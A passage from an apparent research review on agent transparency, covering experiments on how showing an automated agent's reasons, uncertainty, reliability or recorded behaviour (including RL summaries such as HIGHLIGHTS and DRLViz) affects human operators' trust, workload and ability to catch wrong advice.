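Complex traffic reduced the navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down whatever the display showed, except that transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on comprehension. With a transparent display, navigators could still understand the system's reasoning in heavy traffic. This suggests that showing an agent's reasoning can be most valuable in complex situations, even though people then have the least time to read it.

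The quality of the display may have contributed to this result. According to the thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed. They then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. An experience store might take longer to understand if its cues come from a programmer's list.

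Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much the operator has to do. In an invented example, an operator takes 4 seconds to act on advice alone and decides well 80% of the time. With a reason added, they take 6 seconds and decide well 90% of the time. If there are ten threats in a minute, the operator can handle them all either way, and makes nine good decisions with reasons and eight without. If there are 15, the operator can still handle them all on advice alone and makes 12 good decisions, but with reasons they handle only ten and make nine good decisions.

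But seeing reasons can also speed people up. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with an aid. With higher transparency, they were more accurate, decided faster and perceived a lower workload. A reason can save time if it replaces a check the person would have made anyway. The navigators' task was to understand the system, so they had more cause to study its reasoning in full.

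### Six displays for people with seconds to act

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) tested several displays in a much faster task. In an online game, 180 people defended cities by shooting down missiles. Three new missiles appeared every four or five seconds, and 30% of them were harmless because they weren't heading for a city. An aiming agent that was right 80% of the time could move the crosshair for the player.

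Each of six groups of 30 people had a different display. The researchers assigned two displays to each level of the SAT model, a *descriptive* one that informed the player's own decision and a *prescriptive* one that steered the player towards a particular choice. The last column compares the players' session with no help to their session with the display but no aiming agent. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles that players hit with the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles.

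| SAT level | What the display showed | Type | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different shapes for threats and harmless missiles | Prescriptive | −0.04 |
| 1 | Numbers for the order of priority | Descriptive | +0.05 |
| 2 | Squares that were larger and more solid for more important threats | Prescriptive | +0.04 |
| 2 | The path of each missile | Descriptive | +0.04 |
| 3 | Lines joining the targets in the order of the agent's plan | Prescriptive | −0.08 |
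| 3 | A graph of the team's performance | Descriptive | +0.01 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 displays gave the best performance, but this is based only on the priority numbers, since the other level 1 display lowered the score. Both level 2 displays raised it, so level 2 looks more dependable.

They also conclude that descriptive displays worked better than prescriptive ones. Descriptive displays raised the score by 0.03 on average, and prescriptive ones lowered it by 0.03. But the priority numbers told players which missiles to shoot first, so they could just as well count as prescriptive. The gap between the two types would then shrink from 0.06 to about 0.03.

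Each of the three displays that helped most also attached one piece of information to each missile, which the player could use at a glance. But the lines of the agent's plan made the player follow a sequence across the whole screen. For R-CAST, this favours drawing a crowd's expected path on the map over drawing the agent's plan. It also suggests that a piece of information's SAT level is a poor guide to its usefulness. A missile's path counts as level 2 here because it explains the agent's choice of target, but it also shows what will happen next, which sounds like level 3.

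The six displays made no significant difference to workload or awareness. The researchers measured awareness with a short version of SART, a self-rating questionnaire, so they can't rule out that some players knew more about the missiles without feeling that they did.

### A cockpit experiment that favours hiding the reasoning

The strongest recent recommendation against transparency comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. On a simulator, 24 Army aviators simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks. When their estimated workload became too high, the automation could take over one of these tasks.

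In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in or withdraw. It also gave the aviators some control over how the system made its decisions. In the opaque condition, they had only the switches that turned the automation on and off. The researchers also varied whether the automation made each change itself or suggested it and left the decision to the aviator. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session in each of the four combinations.

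Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flights. Their averages only partly support this. The figures below combine sessions in which the aviators made the decisions with sessions in which the automation did.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
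| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Correct understanding of the situation (SAGAT) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Correct expectations of what would come next (SAGAT) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Rated workload hardly differed, but the other four differences are statistically significant, and three of them favour the transparent display. The conclusion about workload seems to come from a sign error. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload, and the reversed scores are lower with the transparent display. They nevertheless describe multitasking and monitoring as worse with that display. Unless the published averages are wrong, the transparent display improved multitasking and projection but made comprehension somewhat worse. These mixed results are a weak basis for hiding the automation's reasoning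 by default.

Comprehension depended more on who made the decision than on what the panel showed. The aviators scored 0.84 on comprehension when they decided whether to hand over a job, and 0.64 when the automation decided. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because one asked which jobs the automation had recently taken over, and people are more likely to remember a handover they chose themselves. Even so, the result suggests that asking operators for consent can keep them informed about an agent without giving them more to read. The cadets in the R-CAST study already had this advantage, because they accepted or overrode each recommendation.

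The panel also explained only why the automation took over a task. It contained no information about the situation outside the aircraft and no past cases, so even a clear result against the panel would not have shown whether pilots benefit from seeing the stored experience behind a piece of advice.

### Differences between operators

An average can also hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency helped only people with better attentional control to use automation more accurately. If the same is true of stored experience, a display could work well in a test with selected pilots but fail with a wider group of operators. If fatigue weakens attentional control, the display could also help a rested operator but not a tired one, although the experiment didn't test this.

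One response is to let people choose how much they see. Vogl and colleagues also recommend transparency on demand, but to avoid the extra workload they attribute to a permanent panel. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this kind of choice in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Greater transparency made people more accurate, but those who could choose the level were no more accurate than those with a fixed level. Choosing is an extra task, and people may not know in advance which recommendation needs a closer look. A button that opens the experience store may therefore go unused when the agent has made a poor match, unless the screen shows some sign that the match is poor.

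## Does it help people follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

Operators can understand an agent's reasoning and still accept its mistakes. A rise in average trust can hide this. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. The operator decides well by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Without the display | With the display |
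|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Right advice rejected | 14 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 21 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Good decisions | 77 | 71 |
| Average trust rating (out of 7) | 5 | 6 |

With the display, the operator trusts the agent more but decides worse. They accept nine more right recommendations and 15 more wrong ones.

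A simple measure of this is the *acceptance gap*, which is the share of right advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice they accept. It is 100 points for someone who always judges the advice correctly, and 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. In the example, it falls from 50 points (80% minus 30%) to 13 points (93% minus 80%).

### A planner that was wrong three times in eight

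Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from IMPACT, a project on planning missions for unmanned vehicles. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants choose between the agent's top recommendation and a backup plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report made the agent's recommendation wrong. Participants had received messages with this information beforehand, so they could catch the error.

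At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or its suitability for the conditions, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart. The highest level also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the results for the two higher levels and the increases between levels, and the top row of this table is derived from those figures.

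| What participants saw | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

At these rates, a participant would choose the better plan in about 5.5 of eight missions when shown only the plans, 6.4 when also shown reasons, and 6.9 when shown uncertainty as well. Someone who accepted every recommendation would get five right, so participants shown only the plans did hardly better than that.

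When warned about uncertainty, people in this experiment rejected significantly more of the wrong plans and continued to accept the right ones. They also trusted the agent's decisions more at the highest level than at the lowest, so trust and calibration improved together.

The agent's mistakes were relatively easy to spot, though. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The agent had left something out. A person who knows that the commander wants a quiet approach, and sees that the agent's reasons cover only speed and sensors, has a good chance of noticing the omission. An agent that misread the situation and gave a false reason would be harder to catch.

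*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) also compared basic information, reasons, and reasons with uncertainty. Participants again performed better and calibrated their trust better with more information, without a significant increase in perceived workload. But they took longer to respond, which Mercado and colleagues had not found.

People may not like the information that helps them most. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two experiments on transparency, warns that showing uncertainty can make people trust an agent less and find it less usable. A designer who chose the display that operators said they liked best might remove the feature that had helped them reject wrong plans.

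### A reason that helped and a time that didn't

In an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person manage a team of robots, choosing a display by its trust ratings would have meant choosing the wrong one. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while they watched for threats and answered messages. On each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. The commander's messages contained the information needed to catch the wrong suggestions. Participants could see what was happening on their current route but not on the alternative, which the researchers told them was at least as safe.

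Twenty people saw only the suggestion. Another 20 also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how long ago the report had come in, for example one hour.

| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and the report's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
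| Acceptance gap | 39 points | 72 points | 50 points |
| Trust score (from 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing people the reason cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by about two thirds (p = 0.001), but adding the age of the report more than doubled that lower number (p = 0.016). The groups didn't differ significantly in how many right suggestions they rejected, so the people who saw only the reason had got better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice.

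Yet the people who saw only the agent's reason gave it the lowest trust scores, and those who also saw the report's age gave it the highest. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.029), although the overall comparison of the three groups was not. Wright and colleagues suggest that the people who saw only the reason stayed more critical of the agent.

The researchers think that the age of a report did harm because it was ambiguous. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog and the report is six hours old, the fog may have lifted or spread since then. People couldn't tell which from the message, so some may have stopped weighing the evidence and accepted the suggestion. This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't test how people understood the times.

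The RoboLeader result matters for R-CAST because the aid in the simulated city ignored how old its reports were. The result suggests showing the operator what a report's age implies, rather than just the age, which looks like the obvious repair. If a crowd walks at 1.5 metres a second and the last report is 15 seconds old, the screen could draw a circle with a radius of about 20 metres around the crowd's last known position. The operator would then see where the crowd might be without having to work it out from the report's age.

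In a second experiment, another 60 people saw what was happening on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons now covered every event on either route and the weight it had given each one. Participants accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions with no reasons, 0.90 with reasons, and 1.50 with reasons and the ages of reports. These differences weren't significant. Wright and colleagues still believe that adding the ages encouraged complacency, partly because people decided faster. The evidence for this is thin, because when the agent was wrong, people who saw the ages took slightly longer to decide on average than the other groups. They were faster than people who saw reasons alone only when they accepted the wrong suggestion.

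People who saw no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 wrong suggestions in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second, which had a fuller map. The fuller map seems to have helped about as much as an explanation. The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment, but *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) draws a similar conclusion. People with the fuller map rejected more of the agent's advice and trusted it less. However, the fuller map made no difference to complacency among those who saw reasons without times.

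If this holds for stored experience, an operator who already has a good view of the street may gain little from seeing the matched record. The record should help most when it shows something the map doesn't.

In the second experiment, people who did worse on a working memory test accepted more wrong suggestions, though their scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

### Trust that grew with a good agent

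Most of these experiments measured trust once, at the end. In *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, Luo, Du and Yang (2020) asked players about their trust repeatedly during a computer game called Treasure Hunter. The player searches a grid of 16 squares for a gold bar worth 500 points. The player loses 10 points for every new square, 100 for falling into a pit, and 1,000 for meeting a monster, which also ends the round. The player's sensors detect a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster, and an assistant uses these readings to recommend the next square.

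Half the time, players saw only a red star on the recommended square. The rest of the time, they also saw a table of the whole option space. It listed each square they could move to, the chances of gold, a pit, the monster or nothing, and the expected score. If the assistant knew that a square didn't hold the monster but couldn't rule out a pit, it gave pit, gold and nothing a chance of one third each:

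expected score = (−100 + 500 + 0) / 3 ≈ 133

If the monster was possible too, each of the four outcomes got a quarter:

expected score = (−1,000 − 100 + 500 + 0) / 4 = −150

The player could see why the first square was the better choice, and what the assistant had passed over.

Two accounts of the experiment give different numbers of participants in their summaries. The 2020 version gives the number recruited, 34, while the later one, Luo, Du and Yang's *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, gives the number analysed, 28. The researchers lost four people's data because the game malfunctioned and excluded two more people because their scores were outliers. Both accounts analyse the same 28 people, so they count as one experiment.

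Each person played five maps with the table and five without, and rated their trust from 1 to 9 after every map. Trust rose steadily to about 8 with the table, but did not change significantly without it, ending at about 6.8. People also followed the recommendations more often with the table (p = 0.01), although they followed nearly all of them either way.

The two versions differ on whether the table led to higher scores. In the 2020 version, a statistical model links the table to higher trust, higher trust to more acceptance of advice, and more acceptance to better scores. The later version reports no significant effect of the table on the score. The statistics printed beside that statement would indicate a significant effect, but they are identical to those for acceptance, so they are probably a copying error. Both results can be true, because each link in the chain can be significant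 while the overall effect is too small to detect. The chain also rests partly on correlations. Players who trusted the assistant more also accepted more advice, but their level of trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

Luo and colleagues conclude that trust became better calibrated. They argue that more trust was appropriate because the assistant scored 91% of what a player who knew the whole map could have scored. That is reasonable, but an assistant this good gives people few chances to reject bad advice. Trust and acceptance would also have risen if the table had simply made players more agreeable.

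Players may also not have been checking the figures, since their trust grew while the assistant showed them probabilities that couldn't all be right. It gave every square that it knew to be safe a 50% chance of holding the gold, but the map has only one gold bar. If three safe squares are open, their chances add up to 150%. The ranking was still useful because safe squares came first, so players could play well without noticing the fault.

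Repeated ratings show how trust develops, but each rating interrupts the task. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) instead measured brain activity with light sensors worn on the head. Their 38 students worked in pairs with an agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. They found it feasible to use brain activity from the 15 seconds before a decision to predict whether a person would trust the agent. Such a signal could track trust without questions, but it would still have to be compared with the agent's record to show whether the trust was deserved.

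### Controllers who judged the plan as well as the reason

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, air traffic controllers have a professional standard for judging an agent. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the plans of many aircraft together. The display circled the *relevant aircraft*, which are those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. With Falcon, the display also drew the planned paths.

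The circles gave the controllers something specific to dispute. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which means the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. If they had been, say, 10 miles apart, it would have taken 25 minutes to reach the minimum separation of five miles. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious, which they could hardly have worked out from its instructions alone.

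The controllers also judged what each agent did with the aircraft it had marked. Hawk kept steering one flight when they thought a competent controller would have let it return to its own navigation. They couldn't understand why, and called it over-controlling. They learned more from Falcon's complete plans, but one controller said there was a lot to interpret.

The controllers' trust changed as they watched. When an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, one controller described "an increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues found that a transparent and safe agent could still fail to win the controllers' trust if it didn't control traffic the way they thought it should.

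The controllers' low opinion of the agents may or may not be well calibrated. A controller who distrusts a safe agent might reject useful help, but the low opinion could be accurate if the agent issues needless instructions, which add to everyone's work. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers commented on the agents without having to accept or reject advice. Asking people to think aloud also invites criticism that a busy controller might not have time to make.

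The study suggests that experts using an experience store would first ask whether the matched cues are the ones that matter, and then separately ask whether the stored action is a good response to them. A cadet might agree that a crowd is medium-sized with a hostile activist but still think sending two squads is a mistake.

### Does a convincing picture persuade people whether or not the agent is right?

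Any display of reasons might lead people to accept more of an agent's advice, right or wrong, because the agent looks thorough and they relax. IMPACT and the first RoboLeader experiment can be used to test this because their results separate acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Information added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
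|---|---|---|
| IMPACT: reasons | +11 | −12 |
| IMPACT: uncertainty | +2 | −14 |
| RoboLeader: a reason | −2 | −35 |
| RoboLeader: the age of the report | +3 | +25 |

Only the last row looks like persuasion. In the other three, people accepted less wrong advice and about as much or more right advice than before. Eloy and colleagues describe a similar result from Hussein and co-workers, who used a simulated drone swarm to compare trust based on the agent's reliability with trust based on its transparency. Transparency-based trust led people to correctly reject more of the swarm's recommendations, while reliability-based trust led them to reject fewer recommendations overall, which could turn into overtrust.

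Some findings, however, support the sceptics. Lee and See's review included pilots who were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Treasure Hunter's players accepted more advice when they had the table of options, but the results don't show whether they got better at telling good advice from bad. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues summarise, people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an imperfect detector. Seeing the detector fail lowered their trust, unless they had read an explanation that it looks for human shapes and might mistake a tree's shadow for one.

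That explanation might have taught people to be wary of the detector around shadows and to trust it elsewhere, which would be good calibration. Or it might have given them an excuse to forgive errors that should have worried them. Trust ratings alone can't show which happened.

The good results seem to differ from the bad ones in that people had something to check the agent's reason against. In IMPACT and RoboLeader, they had messages from a commander. When RoboLeader gave fog as its reason and the commander's message contradicted it, the conflict was plain. Without that message, the same reason would only have made the suggestion sound sensible. The 2008 R-CAST reliability experiment also fits this pattern, since operators corrected more bad advice when they knew something about the agent's weaknesses.

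The objection is therefore strongest where the operator depends on the agent for the facts. Suppose R-CAST recommends two squads because a database wrongly lists someone in a medium-sized crowd as a hostile activist. The screen shows the matched record, and every cue appears to hold. An operator who knows the neighbourhood might recognise the name and spot the error. Anyone else would see a perfect match and think they had more reason than before to accept the mistaken recommendation.

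### Telling people how often the agent is right

A display can show how reliable the agent is, or how confident it is at the moment, instead of its reasons. Luo and colleagues review several such experiments. In one, by McGuirl and Sarter, 15 flight instructors flew 28 short simulated flights with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. They had significantly fewer ice-related stalls when the display kept them up to date on the aid's confidence. In another, people relied more appropriately on an aid for telling friends from enemies when they knew its reliability. But Bagheri and Jamieson found no benefit from telling people how often an aid succeeded at one of the three tasks they were doing.

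Du, Huang and Yang gave 60 people an imperfect threat detector and tested whether the kind of statistic they saw about it affected how they relied on it. People relied on the detector more appropriately when they saw its overall success rate or its predictive values (the share of its reports that are correct) than when they saw its hit rate (the share of real threats it reports) and how often it correctly dismissed harmless cases.

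Hit rate and predictive value can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Of 100 crowds, 10 turn violent. An aid gives a warning for nine of those 10, so its hit rate is 90%. It also gives a warning for 18 of the 90 peaceful crowds, so only nine of its 27 warnings are right, and the predictive value of a warning is 33%. When it gives no warning, it is right 72 times out of 73. An operator deciding whether to believe a warning needs the predictive value, and can't work it out from the hit rate without knowing how common violence is.

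An experience store could in principle provide this kind of figure for each record by tracking how often its action worked when the record matched. R-CAST would first have to store failed actions as well, because its experiences contain only actions that succeeded.

The signal can be very simple. Eloy and colleagues mention an experiment by Kunze and co-workers in which an automated car conveyed its certainty through a simulated heartbeat. Drivers who received this signal took over significantly faster before a collision than drivers who didn't.

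### What a similar past case would add

An *explanation by similar cases* supports advice with one or more past situations that the system treats as similar to the current one. It is the type of explanation closest to a display of stored experience. None of the experiments above used it, but what helped people catch errors in those experiments suggests when a past case would help and when it would mislead.

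A case should help when the agent has missed a change that the operator can see on the map, such as a crowd that has grown. The mismatch between the case and the map is then as easy to spot as a commander's message that contradicts a report of fog. A case could also show what the agent has left out, as the reasons did in IMPACT. For example, if the commander has just ordered all squads to stay away from the school, the operator can see that no cue in the record covers such an order.

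The agent takes its advice from the matched experience, so the experience on the screen will always agree with the advice, even when the advice is wrong. An operator might mistake this agreement for independent evidence that the advice is right.

A display could reduce this danger by also showing the closest experience that led to a different action. In the earlier example of the two crowds, the screen could show R-CAST's choice, experience B (put squads between the crowds), beside experience A (disperse the crowd at the school). The operator could then weigh the two actions. With B alone, they would see only its resemblance to the current situation and one failed cue, which they might explain away.

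An experiment like those with IMPACT and RoboLeader could test whether people use the second case well, by showing some people only the matched experience and others its closest rival too. People should be able to see some of the agent's errors in the record, such as a cue that no longer holds, but not others, such as a false entry in the database. If seeing the matched experience led people to reject more of the visible errors but accept more of the hidden ones, an overall score could miss both effects.

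## What can be shown when the agent learned its experience by trial and error?

R-CAST's experiences can be shown on a screen because people wrote them down. Many agents instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually change their behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, which calculates the action using a large set of numbers called *weights*.

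Such an agent's experience can be stored in three places. The first is its weights, which past attempts have shaped, although no weight corresponds to any one attempt. Some agents also have a running memory, a list of numbers that they update at every step. A third possible place is a buffer or archive of recorded *episodes*, each a complete attempt at the task. The sequence of situations, actions and rewards in an episode is called a *trajectory*. People can follow these recordings, but the trained agent usually doesn't consult them when it acts.

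None of this contains readable cues or expectancies. If such an agent recommends two squads for the crowd near the school, there is no record like e26 to highlight. Even a recording doesn't show which actions were good, because rewards often come late. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) gives the example of a car that hits a wall, where the penalty comes at the crash but the mistake was made earlier.

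A display therefore has to reconstruct the agent's experience, either by showing what caused the decision or by showing past situations that resemble the present one. In R-CAST these are the same, because the matched experience supplies the action. In a trained network they can differ, so an operator might see a past crowd that looks just like the present one while the agent is reacting to something else.

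### Plotting the memory as the agent plays

DRLViz displays the running memory of an agent that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent has to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Taking one out of order ends the game. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it needs its memory to keep track of its progress. At each step, it does the following:

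1. It extracts features from the image in front of it.
2. It combines these features (f) with its previous memory (h) to make a new memory: hₜ = Ψ(hₜ₋₁, fₜ). The memory consists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, and Ψ is a function the agent learned in training.
3. It uses the new memory to calculate a probability for each of five moves, and makes the most probable move.

The main view is a grid with a column for each step and a row for each of the 128 numbers. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. A full game of 525 steps fills 67,200 cells, and no row has a label. Users can sort the rows, for example by how much they change during a chosen interval. They can also replay what the agent saw, follow its path on a floor plan, and lay a timeline of events over the grid to look for rows that change when an event occurs. Another view shows each step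 as a dot on a t-SNE map, with the distortions common to all such maps.

One of the timelines shows how unsure the agent is. Jaunet and colleagues calculate this as 1 minus the variance of the five probabilities, and label 0 as "sure" and 1 as "unsure". But the variance of five probabilities can't exceed 0.16, so an agent that was completely certain would still score 0.84, which a viewer could easily take for serious doubt.

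DRLViz is for developers who want to investigate an agent they have already trained. Three researchers who build such agents tested it. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration and then explored recorded games for 35 minutes. One of them had designed both the agent and its task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz, so the test was not independent.

All three experts found the t-SNE map the most useful view, and they concluded that the agent looked for one item at a time. They also found rows that seemed to work as flags. One expert noticed a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, and took it to mean that the agent had seen the green armour. Other games didn't fit this reading, so he decided that the row recorded whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had picked up the green one.

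The agent calculates its move from the memory, so a whole column of the grid shows a cause of the decision, but nobody can read a whole column. The experts instead looked for single rows that changed at the same time as an event, and such a row may have no influence on the next move. A developer could check by setting the row to zero and watching whether the agent goes for the wrong item. Jaunet and colleagues present the experts' findings as hypotheses for this kind of further testing.

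One test used an easier task and an agent with a memory of 512 numbers. Setting the less active half of those numbers to zero made little difference. Over 100 games, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps instead of 504 and collected about as many health packs. Half of the rows in a display like this may therefore hardly matter, though the test doesn't show which rows in the other half are important.

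A teammate with seconds to act could not work through the grid as the experts did. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) mentions a newer approach by Takagi and co-workers, which groups similar memory states and shows non-experts the main transitions between groups. For the Doom agent, such a display might have one group for each item the agent looks for. It would be quicker to read than the grid, but someone would still have to work out what each group means.

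### Choosing which episodes to show

People can also learn about an agent by watching recordings of it, but there is usually far too much to watch, and most of it is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a program that picks out short clips of important moments. It uses the agent's *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

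I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here is an invented example for an agent that has learned to send squads to crowds:

| Situation | Q: send two squads | Q: send three squads | Q: wait | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, peaceful crowd far from the school | 42 | 40 | 41 | 2 |
| Large crowd with a hostile activist near the school | 20 | 55 | −30 | 85 |
| Medium crowd that may have grown | 48 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

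If there is room for one clip, HIGHLIGHTS picks the second situation. The third comes next, but only because waiting would be a bad choice there. The hard choice is between sending two squads and sending three, which are 2 points apart, and a viewer who sees the agent send three won't learn that the options were so close. Amir and Amir recognise a related problem, which is that when there are many possible actions, the worst may be one the agent would never consider.

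The score also depends on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a badly trained agent hasn't learned that hostile activists matter, and gives the three actions in the second situation values of 45, 44 and 43. The importance is then 2, so the summary leaves out the clip, even though this is the situation in which an operator most needs to watch the agent. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise important situations.

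In the experiments, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important whenever a more important one came up. Each clip covered 40 consecutive steps, so viewers could see what led up to the moment and what followed. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids filling the summary with nearly identical clips by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two.

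In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of agents playing a version of Pac-Man after 200, 400 or 2,000 training games. They compared two agents at a time, chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, and earned 10 cents each time they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

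Clips from the start of the game were much worse than either. They misled people in what should have been the easiest comparison, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. An operator who watches a new agent for only its first few minutes may get the same wrong impression.

The second experiment, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage over random clips and found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the hardest pair. People made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

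These summaries show what an agent does but not why. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes its own summaries as non-causal. A high importance score means the agent estimates that a lot depends on its choice, but the score doesn't identify which feature of the scene led to that choice. HIGHLIGHTS also doesn't select clips to match the current situation, so an operator can't expect to find a precedent for the decision at hand. The participants were members of the public choosing between agents, not teammates working with one under time pressure.

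### Later tests of summaries

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that importance scores tend to select extreme moments. As a result, two agents that handle emergencies in the same way may have similar summaries even if one is much worse the rest of the time, a problem raised in *I Don't Think So* (2021). More recently, researchers have chosen clips to suit the decision the viewer has to make.

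Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, looked at when a person should take over from a self-driving car. They argue that it may not be feasible to explain each situation in real time and expect an immediate decision, so their viewers study a summary beforehand. To score a possible summary, they train a simple program on its clips and test how well the program predicts the agent's actions in other recordings:

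score = (1/n) Σ log P(a | s)

Here P(a | s) is the probability the program gave to the action the agent took, and *n* is the number of test situations. A high score means the clips are a good guide to the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers then built a car with a known weakness. It drove well in three lanes of a simulated motorway, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy limited to a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each of the 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low score, and then chose from pairs of paused scenes the one in which they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise the left lane as the problem.

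This is closer to a teammate's job than choosing between Pac-Man agents, and it suggests that people can learn an agent's weakness from recordings without anyone pointing it out. In the 2008 R-CAST study, by contrast, some operators already knew about the agent's reliability. But a paused scene gives people time to think, and a choice between two scenes implies that one needs action, whereas a real driver has to notice the danger unprompted.

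A pilot study by Menkes and colleagues also found that when a summary contained collisions, people tended to link it with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. This bias fits Lee and See's warning that vivid instances can have too much influence.

Agents can also change after people have got used to them. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the system chose an update from several ready-made policies, picking the one that best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. For some participants, the system switched to the new policy automatically and only notified them. Others saw the old and new policies side by side and chose whether to adopt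 the new one. The comparison used either the grid where they had just corrected the agent, a random grid, or the grid where the policies' scores differed most.

Showing the largest difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped, especially when it had done harm, and helped them calibrate their trust. Without seeing this difference, people tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent. However, finding the most revealing grid requires the correct scoring rule. Solomon and colleagues had one for their game, but a designer may not have one for crowds in a city.

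People prefer written summaries to video clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) turned 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had a language model summarise the agent's habits. The paper compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. Participants rated the text higher on every scale, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video. For one of the three agents, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

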